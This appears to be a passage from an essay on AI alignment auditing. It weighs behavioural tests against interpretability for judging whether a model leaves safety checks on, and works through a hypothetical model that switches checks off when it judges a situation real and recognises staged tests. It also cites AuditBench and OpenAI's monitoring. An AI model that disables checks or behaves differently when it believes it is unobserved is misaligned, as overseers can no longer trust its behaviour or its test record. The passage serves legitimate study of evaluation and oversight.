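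Such a case would not have to show that the model's stated reasons are true, because a model might give a muddled account of why it leaves checks alone and still leave them alone reliably. One true reason would not be enough either. "Because the check protects users" could correctly explain why the model left a check on, but it would not tell us what the model would do with a check that protected nobody.

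OpenAI's present arguments seem to rely on the less demanding claims. The company acknowledges that it can't yet fully trust alignment to prevent harm during research, so it depends heavily on sandboxes and monitoring. At the end of November it proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold should concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. With sandboxes and monitoring, a developer can postpone the question of why its models behave well, but only while containment works and the models remain easy to monitor.

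### More and better tests

An instrumentalist can reply that misleading tests should be replaced with better ones. Suppose the review model switches a check off half the time when it takes a situation to be real, but recognises 99% of staged situations as staged. Its chance of passing one test is 1 − 0.01 × 0.5, or 99.5%, and its chance of passing 200 independent tests is about 37%, so a clean record would prove little. If the staff make their tests realistic enough that the model recognises only 90% of them, the chance of a clean record falls to about one in 28,000. The tests would then give the staff strong evidence without anyone looking inside the model. Anthropic seems to accept part of this argument, since Futurism's *Out of Alignment* reports that the company wants to make its scenarios more realistic.

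The instrumentalist can also point out that internal tools require extra access and may add little. In AuditBench, they did worse than the best prompting tools, and none of the internal tools that Karvonen and colleagues tried helped. But behavioural evidence can be expensive. METR estimates that its six days of reading messages and transcripts used about $400,000 worth of computing on OpenAI's models.

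The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and that the staff know how many of them the model recognises as tests. Two hundred variants of one scenario are closer to a single test, as Anthropic concluded about Haiku 4.5. A model's remarks are also a poor measure of what it recognises. Probes or steering can give a better estimate, so even an auditor who cares only about prediction may have to examine the model's internals to check her tests.

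Broader testing also tends to cover failures people have already thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described how staff using a long-running model inside the company saw failures that its existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, used those failures to build new evaluations that should catch them next time, and restored limited access.

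Rare misconduct is even harder to detect. If the review model misbehaved on one real opportunity in 10,000, it would have a 98% chance of passing 200 tests even if it recognised none of them as tests. The staff would need about 30,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. They would need far fewer if they knew what triggered the behaviour and could recreate it in a test. In AuditBench, one group of target models expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when a conversation turned to specific laws. Using chat alone, the investigator discovered this in one of 16 runs on one version. When it could also see which features were active inside the model, including some related to regulation and AI governance, it asked about AI policy and discovered the behaviour in eight of 16 runs.
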